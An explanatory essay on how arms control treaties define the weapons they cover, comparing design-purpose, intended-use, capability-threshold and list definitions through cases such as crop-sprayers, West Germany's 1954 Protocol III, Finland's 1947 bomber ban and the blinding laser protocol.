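# How Arms Control Treaties Define the Weapons They Cover: Designed Purpose, Capability Thresholds and Research Exemptions

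## What a weapon definition in a treaty has to do

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit certain weapons, give them up or not use them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons. Each treaty needs a definition that fixes which objects, substances or activities the treaty covers. This definition is hard to write because nearly all military technology is dual-use, meaning that it also has civilian applications. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian use.

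A treaty's definition of a weapon largely determines what states give up, what inspectors may look for, and what civilian industry keeps. The Treaty of Versailles, which restricted Germany's production of war material after the First World War, shows how much the wording can matter. Vaynman and Volpe, drawing on the historian Richard Shuster, recount that Allied inspectors had orders to separate machinery for general use from machinery, such as gun lathes, "especially intended" for making war material. Many of Germany's roughly 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods. One firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway development. Germany kept much of its machine-tool base, and inspectors had to return repeatedly, sometimes by surprise, to check that nobody had secretly converted a factory to make war material.

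### Four ways to draw the line

Drafters have four basic ways to define a weapon. Under a design-purpose definition, an item counts as a weapon if its makers designed it to be one. The evidence is the object itself and its paperwork, and a change of owner does not affect whether it counts.

Under an intended-use definition, the same object can be legal for one holder and illegal for another, depending on what each plans to do with it. The chemical and biological weapons conventions apply this test through a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Design purpose and intended use are both purpose tests, because each depends on someone's aim.

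A capability threshold covers anything whose range, payload or other measure of performance exceeds a stated figure, regardless of who built it or why.

The simplest method is a list that names each item the rule covers. Export control lists, which set out the goods that need a licence to leave a country, usually combine names with performance limits.

A treaty can also leave its weapon undefined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons, does not define "nuclear weapon". Many of the practical limits instead apply earlier, to fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium at a bomb's core). Vaynman and Volpe describe the treaty as banning the weapon but leaving states free to produce this material if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency verify that the use is peaceful.

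### A crop-spraying aircraft under each method

A crop-sprayer, which is a tank, a pump and a row of nozzles on a small aircraft, could be a biological weapon if its tank held a suspension of anthrax spores instead of pesticide. A report to the UN Security Council (2005) describes field trials in 1988 with an aerosol spray device that Iraq had modified specifically for its biological weapons programme. According to the Minnesota Daily's *U.N. Inspectors Return to Iraqi Airfield*, UN inspectors believed that Iraq had also built a dozen "Zubaidy" devices, sprayers for mounting on helicopters, but never confirmed that these were destroyed. The lists that the UN later used for Iraq therefore cover sprayers at length. Those lists served sanctions and monitoring rather than a treaty, but their drafters also had to deal with equipment that has both civilian and military uses.

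A design-purpose test covers the Zubaidy device but not a standard factory-built crop-duster. To apply it, inspectors need drawings, purchase orders, trial reports or physical traces of modification. If the definition uses "designed" instead of "designed or modified", it may also exclude a converted farm sprayer.

A definition based on intended use gives the aircraft no fixed status. The farmer's plane is outside the definition until somebody plans to load it with a pathogen, and then it is inside, even though the plane is unchanged. Evidence of such a plan includes orders, training, who controls the airfield and what is in the cold store next door, and very little of this is visible from outside.

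When a definition sets a performance limit, laboratory tests can settle whether an item is covered. The UN Security Council's *Goods Review List* (2002) covers aircraft sprayers that can disperse particles with an "ultimate mean size" of 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) or less, at more than one litre of liquid a minute. Particles that small hang in the air and get deep into the lungs. Most ordinary crop-dusters aren't covered, because they spray much coarser drops to keep the liquid from drifting off the field. But drop size depends heavily on the nozzle, which a mechanic can swap, so the entry also covers specially designed nozzles, pumps and tanks.

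The Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods, sets its limit for sprayers at a droplet size of 50 microns and a flow rate of two litres a minute. Its *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) applies the size limit to the *initial* droplet, which shrinks by evaporation after leaving the nozzle, so this figure and the UN list's do not measure the same thing. The Group names two acceptable laser methods for measuring droplets because no international standard exists yet. It also exempts sprayers if their owners can demonstrate that the equipment cannot deliver biological agents as an infectious aerosol. The UN list's chemical section covers spraying equipment that produces drops of up to 300 microns, if it runs at one bar or more and is made of certain corrosion-resistant materials,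 so a crop-sprayer that falls outside the biological entry could still fall under the chemical one.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among states that supply missile technology, uses a much cruder measure. Its technical annex, MTCR (2024), covers drones that can navigate by themselves, or fly under control beyond the operator's sight, and that carry an aerosol system holding more than 20 litres, whatever the drop size. The annex gives pesticides for crop dusting as an example of an aerosol. This entry therefore covers a farm drone with a 25-litre tank but not a piloted crop-duster with a tank many times larger, because it applies only to unmanned aircraft.

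Finally, a definition can list the covered items by name. The UN Security Council's *Plan for Future Ongoing Monitoring and Verification of Iraq's Compliance* (1995) includes "crop sprayers" and aircraft sprayers among the equipment that Iraq had to declare, though it did not ban them. Anyone who can recognise a crop-sprayer can apply the rule. The 1995 revision was partly meant to make the rules easier to use, since the earlier, more generic descriptions had left customs officers unsure which goods they had to report. The separate list for imports adds a minimum flow of one litre a minute, which any working crop-duster exceeds.

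### Covering too much and covering too little

A definition can fail by covering harmless things or by missing dangerous ones. The 1995 entry deliberately covers every crop-duster in the country to be sure of including the few that matter. That may be reasonable when the consequence is a declaration form, but it is harder to justify when the consequence is a refusal. *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List*, a notice on the 2002 changes, reports that goods on the new list needed review by the Sanctions Committee and proof that they were for civilian use only, while other goods needed only a check by UN officials. Later that year, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002), one delegate complained that the committee was blocking requests for trucks and that this badly hurt the distribution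 of relief goods.

Drafters can reduce over-coverage by raising a threshold, but each increase also exempts some equipment that could be used for weapons. Between 1995 and 2002, the minimum flask capacity for laboratory shakers on the UN lists rose from 5 litres to 250, and the minimum for freeze-dryers rose from 1 kilogram of ice a day to 5. Anyone willing to use several smaller machines could then buy them with less scrutiny. The Australia Group acknowledges this weakness in its own list. Its experts propose warning industry about farm-spraying drones with a payload of 20 litres or less, which is roughly where the missile regime's coverage stops, but the warning would not impose a licence requirement.

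Purpose tests have no adjustable threshold. In principle, an intended-use test covers exactly the sprayers that somebody means to misuse. In practice, missing evidence of intent can lead to covering a legitimate sprayer or overlooking one meant for misuse.

### Distinguishability and integration

The technology partly determines how much evidence a definition requires and how hard that evidence is to get. Vaynman and Volpe built a theory around this, using two properties to replace the yes-or-no label "dual-use" that other scholars had tended to rely on. That label puts armoured vehicles in the same category as nuclear plants.

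Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the physical characteristics of the two versions, whether they come out of the same development and production process, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one converts into the other. Battleships are easy to identify as military by their heavy guns, armour and bespoke construction, while military and civilian biotechnology are hard to tell apart, in part because some of the agents are microscopic.

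Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Its indicators are the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, since cheap technology spreads. Ships and aircraft are widely used in both sectors. Nuclear technology, though important, is less integrated because it is used for a few military purposes and to generate electricity, mostly at separate, secured sites.

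When military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, states need more information to detect cheating, which often requires on-site inspections. When a technology is widespread, those inspections reveal too much about other activities. An inspector who checks a civilian drone factory for hidden armed drones also learns about commercial power systems and the production base for other military drones. States can usually cope with one of these problems. They accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear plants because it revealed little about the rest of their forces, and they did without inspectors under the 1922 naval treaty because intelligence services could recognise a battleship. But if a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike, states will refuse any inspection thorough enough to verify a deal. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

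| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspection |
| **Wide use** | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspection | Cyber weapons, drones from 2006, space technology from 1970: no agreement |

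To test the theory, they listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era (from about 1760). This gave 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed character over time. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components, enabling technologies, logistics and means of production, so semiconductors and high-performance computers do not appear. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and counted as support for the theory, even though states had never had much reason to limit them. For each episode they wrote a case study, scored both properties as high or low, and examined whether negotiators reached a deal and how it handled verification. On their own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

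The most persuasive cases are those in which a single technology changed over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launches used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missiles, so Washington demanded inspections of both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known open sites. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

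During talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned systems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans replied that they would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but they struggled to find any provision that would let the Soviets verify this. The two sides were in effect disagreeing about how to define a weapon, with the Soviets relying on capability and the Americans on intended use.

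The overall tally calls for more caution, because Vaynman and Volpe graded their own cases and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. One of the five is motor vehicles, for which they list no agreement and no attempt at one, though they do list attempts for cyber weapons, drones and space. The motor vehicle case is therefore weak evidence that the technology prevented an agreement. Chemical technology and post-1953 biotechnology are a bigger problem. Both score low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civilian integration, yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biotechnology in the dead zone. They explain the exception for chemicals by saying that the weapons had only a niche military role, but they say the same of biological weapons. The identical scores also cannot explain why the chemical convention has intrusive inspections while the biological convention has no verification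 system.

Drafters can also work around the scores, because distinguishability concerns the difference between military and civilian uses, and a treaty can base its limits on something else. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is much easier to observe than their production. A performance limit can also help. If a treaty covers every sprayer above a certain output, nobody has to establish whether the owner really grows wheat, but many wheat farmers will then have paperwork to complete.

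Vaynman and Volpe forecast that artificial intelligence will fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both armies and companies will use them for almost everything. They suggest rules on behaviour instead of capabilities, but concede that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their concepts to the computing clusters that train AI models and reaches a more mixed conclusion. Thousands of advanced chips, with the power and cooling they need, make a visible industrial site. But one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and a monitor confirming the size of a single training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power.

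## The 1954 protocol on West European armaments

In October 1954 seven West European states signed Protocol III to the modified Brussels Treaty. The protocol combines nearly all of these methods. It recorded West Germany's promise not to manufacture on its territory atomic, biological or chemical weapons, or certain missiles, mines, warships and bombers. West Germany had a very large chemical industry and wanted to build nuclear reactors, so the definitions had to leave much civilian work unrestricted.

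### From a European army to a German promise

After the Korean War began in 1950, the NATO allies wanted West German troops, but France feared an independent German army. Dankward Gerhold, in a chapter of Tanner (1992), *From Versailles to Baghdad*, describes two attempts to satisfy both sides. In May 1952 six states signed a treaty for a European Defence Community (EDC), which would have put German soldiers into a common European army. The French National Assembly took ratification off its agenda at the end of August 1954, and the plan collapsed. Britain then proposed bringing West Germany and Italy into the Brussels Treaty, a defence pact of 1948. A conference in London settled the outlines by 3 October, and the states signed the protocols in Paris on 23 October. The states took most of the protocols' weapon definitions from the EDC treaty.

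The 1948 Brussels Treaty was partly a precaution against Germany, and its preamble mentioned steps to take if Germany renewed "a policy of aggression". The 1954 text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955), replaces that wording with a commitment to European unity. It also creates Western European Union, the organisation that would supervise the arms limits.

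Protocol III takes the form of a declaration by the German Chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, which the other governments "take note of and record their agreement with". Germany promised not to manufacture the weapons on its territory, but it could still buy or own them. It gave up that option for nuclear weapons only when it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

Annex II defines the atomic, chemical and biological weapons that Germany would not make, and Annex III does the same for conventional ones. Annex IV lists the types whose stocks an inspection agency would count in every member state on the European mainland. The Western European Union Council could change Annex III by a two-thirds vote, but only if Germany requested the change and NATO's supreme commander recommended it. For Annex II, the protocol provides only that the Council shall define the weapons more closely and keep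 the definitions up to date.

### Atomic weapons and the 500-gram rule

Annex II defines an atomic weapon as any weapon that "contains, or is designed to contain or utilise" nuclear fuel or radioactive isotopes and is "capable of mass destruction, mass injury or mass poisoning", whether by a nuclear explosion or by radioactivity alone. The definition covers a bomb that only scatters radioactive dust, as well as an empty bomb casing designed to hold plutonium. It sets no numerical threshold for "mass", and because it starts from "any weapon", it does not help decide whether a disputed object is a weapon.

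Parts and materials themselves count as atomic weapons if they are "especially designed for, or primarily useful in" such a weapon. The second phrase covers items that nobody designed for a bomb. Applying it requires comparing an item's uses, so the item's status can change with the market. A fast electrical switch that only bomb-makers buy would count as an atomic weapon, but it might no longer count if manufacturers of hospital equipment started buying more of them than bomb-makers do.

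Nuclear fuel includes plutonium, uranium-233, uranium-235 and any other material that can release substantial atomic energy. For uranium-235 in enriched uranium, the annex sets a threshold of 2.1 per cent by weight. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent and the uranium in a typical bomb about 90 per cent, so the threshold covers the fuel of most modern power stations. Possessing fuel does not amount to having a weapon, because fuel is only one part of the definition.

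The EDC treaty had closed that gap with a quantity threshold. In February 1952 a working party of American, British and French officials drafted a rule that producing less than 500 grams of nuclear fuel a year would not count as contributing to atomic weapons. *The United States High Commissioner for Germany to the Department of State*, a telegram from High Commissioner McCloy (1952), contains their draft. The treaty signed in May, printed in French in the Dutch treaty gazette Tractatenblad (1952), instead treats any fuel produced above 500 grams in a year as a substance specially designed for atomic weapons or essentially useful for them.

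Under the draft, a producer of 600 grams lost a guarantee but could still argue that the fuel was for research. The treaty ruled out that argument by making the quantity determine the purpose. The limit was also very tight, since a country producing 500 grams a year would need about twelve years to accumulate the roughly six kilograms of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

McCloy saw a different weakness in the February draft, which was that its definition of weapons did not cover plants that could produce weapons or large amounts of nuclear fuel. He suggested that Adenauer make a commitment on these plants in a separate letter. Adenauer wrote a letter on atomic energy, dated 27 May 1952. The minister Anthony Nutting told the British Parliament that it promised laws against developing, producing or possessing atomic weapons, and against importing or producing more than very small quantities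 of nuclear fuel (Hansard, 1954).

After the EDC failed, the 1954 annex dropped the EDC treaty's 500-gram presumption but kept the rest of the atomic definition almost word for word. *The Acting Secretary of State to the United States Delegation*, a U.S. State Department telegram from October 1954, explains some of the bargaining. Someone had suggested raising the limit to 1,000 grams. Adenauer would not accept a figure without technical experts present but offered to keep production to a "reasonable amount" for five years. The physicist Werner Heisenberg then met his British colleague John Cockcroft to discuss a limit. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Heisenberg said that German planners had so far kept to the proposed EDC restrictions. The quantity had therefore moved from the treaty's definition into an informal understanding, which governments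 could revise without amending a treaty.

### Research in 1952 and 1954

The EDC treaty was also much stricter about research. Article 107 prohibited technical research on war material, and the building of prototypes, without a permit from the Community's executive. The executive had to grant one unless it saw a danger to the Community's internal security. A laboratory that worked without a permit risked a fine of up to 100,000 units of account, or a million in serious cases.

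The executive also could not license the most sensitive weapons in "strategically exposed" areas without a unanimous decision of the member governments. Everyone understood the phrase to mean West Germany, although the treaty did not name it. In the U.S. State Department's *Paper Agreed Upon by Secretary of State Acheson, Foreign Secretary Eden* (1952), Adenauer agreed to say that Germany would not consider the restriction discriminatory. He also agreed to prevent research on these weapons unless the Community asked for it, with an exception for medical, industrial and "other non-military" science.

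Protocol III bans manufacture but does not limit research. Both annexes of forbidden weapons begin by excluding all apparatus, parts, installations, substances and organisms that are in civilian use or serve "scientific, medical and industrial research", whether pure or applied. The EDC treaty had a nearly identical exclusion that did not cover atomic weapons, and the 1954 drafters extended it to include them.

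Adenauer's letter uses the word "non-military", but neither treaty's exclusion does. Read literally, the 1954 clause could exempt a single experimental weapon built in a laboratory to study how it works, because studying weapons is also applied science. Nobody seems to have relied on that reading, which would have made much of the ban ineffective. Adding "non-military" to the clause would have ruled it out.

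| | EDC treaty, 1952 (never in force) | Protocol III, 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted activities** | Production, trade, prototypes and technical research without a permit | Manufacture on German territory |
| **Nuclear fuel** | Over 500 grams produced in a year counts as weapon material | No quantity |
| **Civilian and research exclusion** | All listed weapons except atomic ones | All listed weapons |
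| **Factories** | Means of production specially designed for the weapons | Factories "earmarked solely" for them |
| **Surface warships** | Over 1,500 tons | Over 3,000 tons |
| **Submarines** | All | Over 350 tons |
| **Aircraft** | All military aircraft and certain parts | "Bomber aircraft for strategic purposes" |

### Chemical and biological weapons

The protocol defines a chemical weapon as equipment "expressly designed to use, for military purposes", the harmful properties of a chemical. The long list of properties includes some unexpected ones, such as growth-regulating properties, which herbicides have, and "anti-lubricating" properties, which would suit a substance for wrecking engines.

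The definition also covers any chemical that has these properties and is "capable of being used" in such equipment. This capability test has no threshold, and by itself it would cover a large part of the chemical industry. A third paragraph removes most of that coverage by excluding equipment and quantities that "do not exceed peaceful civilian requirements".

The definition of biological weapons follows the same pattern for "harmful insects or other living or dead organisms, or their toxic products". It covers organisms only if their nature and amount make them usable in the equipment, so a small laboratory culture may fall outside the definition even without considering civilian needs.

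The civilian requirement makes more sense for substances than for hardware. A shell expressly designed to spread poison gas has no peaceful use, so civilians require none. The paragraph is also the part of the protocol closest to the later chemical and biological conventions, under which the type and quantity of an agent must also fit a permitted purpose. The 1954 text does not specify whose requirements count or over what period.

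### Missiles, warships and bombers

Annex III defines a guided missile as one whose speed or direction "can be influenced after the instant of launching", and it counts combustion as such an influence. The definition therefore covers rockets that most people would call unguided, if their motors keep burning after launch and change their speed in flight.

The exemption for small anti-aircraft missiles came out of an argument in 1952. The UK Cabinet's *Germany* (1952), a memorandum by the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, reports that Adenauer had claimed the right to make short-range missiles against Soviet air attack. Britain had resisted because the factories might fall into enemy hands, and because a country that could make short-range missiles might fairly soon be able to make long-range ones. The Americans wanted the Germans to develop the missiles.

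One option in the UK Cabinet (1952) memorandum was to exempt these weapons "subject to very careful definition". The military chiefs supported it, and officials thought the risk negligible because they believed the Germans to be four years behind. Eden's own objections were political. The exemption went into the EDC treaty that month and passed unchanged into Protocol III. It covers short-range guided missiles for anti-aircraft defence that stay within all of these limits:

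- length of 2 metres
- diameter of 30 centimetres
- speed of 660 metres per second
- ground range of 32 kilometres
- warhead weight of 22.5 kilograms

An inspector can check two of these limits with a tape measure and another with a scale, but speed and range need a test or a calculation. The missile must also be "for anti-aircraft defence", so the exemption still includes a purpose test. The limits only partly address Britain's second worry, because they keep the missiles small but don't stop engineers from learning how to guide a bigger one.

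The annex defines the naval mines it bans by their firing mechanism. These "influence mines" explode automatically in response to an outside influence, such as a passing ship's magnetic field. The annex also limits the displacement of warships and bans any warship propulsion other than steam, diesel or petrol engines, gas turbines or jet engines. Its five-word entry for strategic bombers specifies no range or bomb load and does not define a strategic purpose.

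### A chlorine stock and a reactor's fuel

Suppose a German chemical works in the late 1950s keeps 1,000 tonnes of chlorine in pressurised tanks to sell for plastics and water treatment. That is several times the roughly 150 tonnes that German troops released at Ypres in 1915, in the first large gas attack of the First World War.

The tanks are not weapons, since nobody expressly designed them for military use. The chlorine meets the capability test because it has asphyxiating properties and could fill a gas cylinder or a shell, and the test does not require that the cylinders or shells exist. But the chlorine is exempt if the stock fits "peaceful civilian requirements", which it clearly does if customers take 1,000 tonnes every two weeks.

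If sales halve and the stock doubles, the company might be preparing for war or might have misjudged the market. The protocol classifies the surplus the same way in both cases, because the paragraph on quantities does not mention intent. The general exclusion for substances "used for civilian purposes" does not clearly cover the surplus, because chlorine unsold in a tank is not in use. The company could answer that it expects new orders, and without a reference period or a figure for national demand, an inspector would have trouble proving otherwise.

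Suppose a university's research reactor needs uranium enriched to 20 per cent, with four kilograms of uranium-235 in its core. That enrichment is well over the 2.1 per cent threshold, so the uranium is nuclear fuel. It would be an atomic weapon only if it were especially designed for a bomb or primarily useful in one. Fuel plates made to fit a reactor are not designed for a bomb. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent would more plausibly count as primarily useful in a bomb, since bomb programmes were its main users in the 1950s. But the research exclusion covers uranium at any enrichment and in any amount, as long as the university uses it for research.

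Under the EDC treaty, by contrast, those four kilograms would have counted as atomic weapon material if a German plant had produced them within a year. They were eight times the 500-gram limit, and no research exclusion was available. The rule also limited the size of reactors. A reactor running on natural uranium produces roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so a limit of 500 grams a year allows about 1.4 megawatts of continuous operation. That is enough for experiments but far too little for a power station.

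When the 1954 drafters gave up a numerical threshold, they also gave up a set point at which inspectors would start asking questions. In the mid-1950s, for example, plutonium separated from spent fuel was arguably "primarily useful" in bombs, but a laboratory studying it was exempt. A laboratory that had finished its study and put the plutonium in a vault had a weaker claim to the exemption, much like the company with the unsold chlorine.

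### Inspections and borderline cases

The Agency for the Control of Armaments, with a staff of about fifty in Paris, was responsible for applying these definitions. Under its founding protocol, it had to direct its controls to finished weapons and components, "and not to processes", and exclude materials and products for civilian use. These limits protected industry from intrusion, but they also made it hard for inspectors to follow a chemical through a plant, where they might first notice a suspicious surplus of chlorine.

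Each year the agency sent governments a questionnaire about their stocks and production. Its staff compared the replies with NATO data, national budgets, trade journals and advertisements, and then carried out inspections. Gerhold's chapter in Tanner cites the agency's former director, Admiral Cantù, for an average of 70 inspections a year between 1968 and 1973 across the seven states. Inspectors usually worked in threes and normally gave at least five working days' notice. At depots they counted equipment and sampled ammunition. At private factories they compared output with orders and capacity, but raw material prices and earlier shortfalls affected the figures, and Cantù concluded that only repeated visits to the same plant gave the necessary accuracy.

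Annex IV, the list of stocks to count, raised some of the hardest questions. It includes military aircraft but leaves out trainers, except "operational types used for training purposes", so officials had to decide how to treat a training aircraft that could also fly combat missions. The annex also includes small craft that can exceed 30 knots and carry "offensive armament". This made it difficult to classify a fast minelayer armed only with 40-millimetre anti-aircraft guns. Its speed was easy to measure, but its weapons were harder to categorise because the crew could lay mines to protect a harbour or to close an enemy's, and could fire the guns at small boats as well as aircraft. Governments and the agency usually settled such questions together in their daily work.

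Gerhold judges that the control regime worked satisfactorily, mainly because Germany wanted to demonstrate compliance. The legal basis was weak. A 1957 convention to regulate the inspection of private firms never took effect because France did not ratify it. France also ignored the rule that gave the Council a vote on the size of French nuclear stocks in continental Europe. The inspections are modest evidence that the definitions worked, because they tested these among allies and on a government that wanted to show it was complying.

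### Amendments and the nuclear merchant ship

Between 1958 and 1984 the Council changed Annex III eleven times. Six of the changes concerned only the navy, mostly to allow larger ships and submarines. Each time a limit rose, German shipyards could also build up to the new limit for export, because the protocol restricted manufacture regardless of who would own the ship. The effect on exports became a grievance in the 1970s, when foreign navies asked German yards for vessels above the limits and some large orders went to neighbouring countries.

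One amendment tightened the rules. In 1968 the Council prohibited nuclear propulsion for German warships, although Germany had not requested the change. The *Otto Hahn*, a nuclear-powered merchant ship that Germany had built for scientific and industrial research, entered service that year, and the civilian and research exclusion plainly covered it. According to Gerhold's chapter in Tanner, other members seem to have thought that Germany would soon ask to build nuclear submarines, and France, which had launched its first nuclear-powered vessel only in 1967, may have wanted to protect its lead.

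The 1954 annex already banned warships "driven by means other than steam" or a few other engine types, so it is surprising that the Council needed the amendment. The drafters may well have meant this ban to cover reactors, but a ship's reactor boils water, and the steam drives a turbine. On Gerhold's reading, nuclear warships were therefore legal all along, because the clause described only the last stage of the machinery, not the source of heat.

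The episode is an early example of a research exclusion letting a country acquire a skill with obvious military value. But the submarine tonnage limits were too low for a reactor until about 1971, and by then the ban was in place. Nuclear submarines are also expensive and need deep water, while the German navy mainly operated in shallow coastal seas. Gerhold found no serious German interest in them. The other governments were responding to the skill German engineers had demonstrated with the merchant ship.

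### The end of the protocol and the German War Weapons List

Germany eventually got the naval limits removed by telling its allies that it could not help make weapons more cheaply through joint production while the restrictions applied. The Council deleted the whole warship paragraph in July 1980, including the ban on nuclear propulsion, and lifted the remaining conventional production limits in June 1984. The counting of conventional stocks was to end by 1986. The ban on making atomic, biological and chemical weapons remained in force.

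The treaty ended when its members left. The record for *Protocol No.III on the Control of Armaments* (UK Parliament, 1954) lists denunciations from 2010, with France's taking effect on 30 June 2011. By then Germany had renounced the same three kinds of weapon in other treaties, including the 1990 settlement on reunification.

Much of the 1954 wording remained in German law after the protocol ended. According to Gerhold's chapter in Tanner, Part A of the War Weapons List, attached to an April 1961 statute on the control of war weapons, matched the armaments under the agency's control. In recent versions, Part A covers atomic, biological and chemical weapons. It still opens by excluding devices, substances and organisms that serve civilian purposes or scientific, medical or industrial research "in pure and applied science", in nearly the same words as the protocol. The atomic entry still defines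 a weapon by both what it contains or is meant to contain and its capacity for mass destruction. The German test for parts is whether they are "essential" to such a weapon, which is closer to the French of the 1952 treaty than to the English "primarily useful".

The chemical and biological entries have changed more. They still cover equipment specially intended for military use of the agents, but they now name many of the agents individually. A German chemical company can now look up a nerve agent by name instead of working out whether a substance with "paralysant" properties could be used in a weapon.

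## Weapons defined by what they were designed for

The phrase "expressly designed" in the 1954 protocol makes a weapon's status depend on what its maker set out to build. Treaties on bombers, lasers, fire bombs, mines and cluster bombs all use similar phrases, and small differences in wording determine which weapons armies may keep.

### How to prove what a thing was designed for

The best evidence of a weapon's design purpose is usually the written specification, in which an army tells a manufacturer what it wants. Test records also help, because engineers measure the effects they care about. If they timed how long a shell's smoke hides a tank, they probably wanted a smoke shell. Contracts, training manuals and even advertisements can also establish the purpose. In 1995, sales literature from the Chinese company Norinco listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the uses of its portable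 laser, the ZM-87.

Foreign governments rarely see the internal papers, so they infer a weapon's purpose from the weapon itself. Some features make sense for only one purpose. Napalm, for example, contains a thickener that makes burning fuel stick to whatever it hits, which would be pointless in a smoke shell. Other features are ambiguous. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2026) describes an artillery shell that scatters 116 felt wedges soaked in white phosphorus, a chemical that ignites in air. The felt slows the burning so that the smoke lasts longer, which suggests the shell was designed to produce smoke, but the wedges also set fire to roofs.

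### Design words from narrowest to broadest

During the Winter War of 1939–40, Finnish mechanics fitted bomb racks to a donated DC-2 airliner, and a crew flew it on a bombing raid. Whether a treaty would count that aircraft as a bomber depends on how it defines the term.

A rule on aircraft built "solely" or designed "primarily" for bombing would not cover an airliner converted to carry bombs, because the manufacturer built it to carry passengers. A rule on aircraft "specifically designed" for bombing, even as one role among several, would cover it only if the manufacturer had planned for bombs. A rule on aircraft "designed or modified" for bombing would cover it once mechanics fitted bomb racks. A rule on aircraft "capable of" carrying bombs would cover it even before then, along with most other airliners.

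Finland's 1947 peace treaty contains much of this range. The Finnish examples in the table come from the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty of Peace with Finland* (1948), and the others come from two later treaties.

| Wording | Where it appears | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| "specially designed for and used solely by" | Finland 1947, equipment of airborne troops | Anything other troops also use |
| "designed primarily as" | Finland 1947, bombers | Fighters that can also drop bombs |
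| "specifically designed", as the sole function or one of several | Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Lasers that blind people only incidentally |
| "designed" | Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Mines designed for vehicles (disputed) |
| "designed or adapted" | Finland 1947, military aircraft as war material | Unconverted civilian aircraft |
| "capable of" | Finland 1947, torpedoes "capable of being manned" | Only torpedoes that nobody can ride |

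The Finnish treaty imposed a milder obligation on the aircraft it defined more broadly. Finland could not own any aircraft "designed primarily" as a bomber of the banned kind. Aircraft "designed or adapted" for combat counted only as war material, which Finland could keep to the extent that its permitted forces needed it. The rule for factory equipment covered only machines that were specially designed for making war material and "not technically convertible to civilian use", so a gun lathe was exempt if engineers could convert it to make axles.

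In an exception, however, a narrow word broadens the treaty's coverage. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts munitions designed "exclusively" for air defence. The word "primarily" would have exempted more weapons.

### Finland's bombers

Article 13 of the 1947 treaty allowed Finland 60 military aircraft, but none "designed primarily as bombers with internal bomb-carrying facilities". An earlier text from the 1946 peace conference, published by the US Office of the Historian, has a limit of 120 aircraft but almost identical wording on bombers.

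The phrase about internal facilities means the rule depends on a judgement about purpose and also on a feature that a foreign attaché can look for, the bomb bay. It also ties the rule to the technology of the 1940s. Finland's MiG-21 fighters, bought in the 1960s, could carry about a tonne of bombs under their wings, as much as many light bombers of the Second World War, but the clause did not affect them.

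A harder case was the Ilyushin Il-28, a Soviet light jet bomber with an internal bomb bay. According to the Finnish Air Force Museum, Finland bought two in 1959 and two more in 1965. The first was a bomber variant and the other three were reconnaissance versions. The air force flew them until 1981 to take aerial photographs, watch the sea and sample radioactivity. The Federation of American Scientists instead describes them as unarmed aircraft for towing targets.

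On a strict reading, the bomber variant broke the treaty however Finland used it, because removing an aircraft's weapons does not change what its designers set out to build. The reconnaissance version is less clear, since its designers had adapted a bomber's airframe for another job. But the Soviet Union, one of the two powers whose interpretation of the treaty mattered most, sold Finland the aircraft. FAS notes that in 1962 the Soviet leader Khrushchev agreed to withdraw Il-28s from Cuba along with the missiles there. The Il-28s in Finland and Cuba had the same basic design, so design alone cannot explain the different treatment.

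### Blinding lasers

The protocol on blinding lasers belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The ban therefore still applies if a maker adds a rangefinder to such a weapon and calls that its main function.

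Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and many of these lasers can damage eyes. The protocol does not prohibit them, because it excludes blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. It also covers only harm to the naked eye or to an eye with corrective lenses. A laser designed to blind only people looking through binoculars would therefore fall outside the definition.

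This made anti-sensor lasers a difficult case. In the mid-1990s the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, to find and disable enemy optics. Critics objected that it would also blind the soldiers looking through them. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1995, so nobody had to decide whether blinding was one of the weapon's functions or a side effect.

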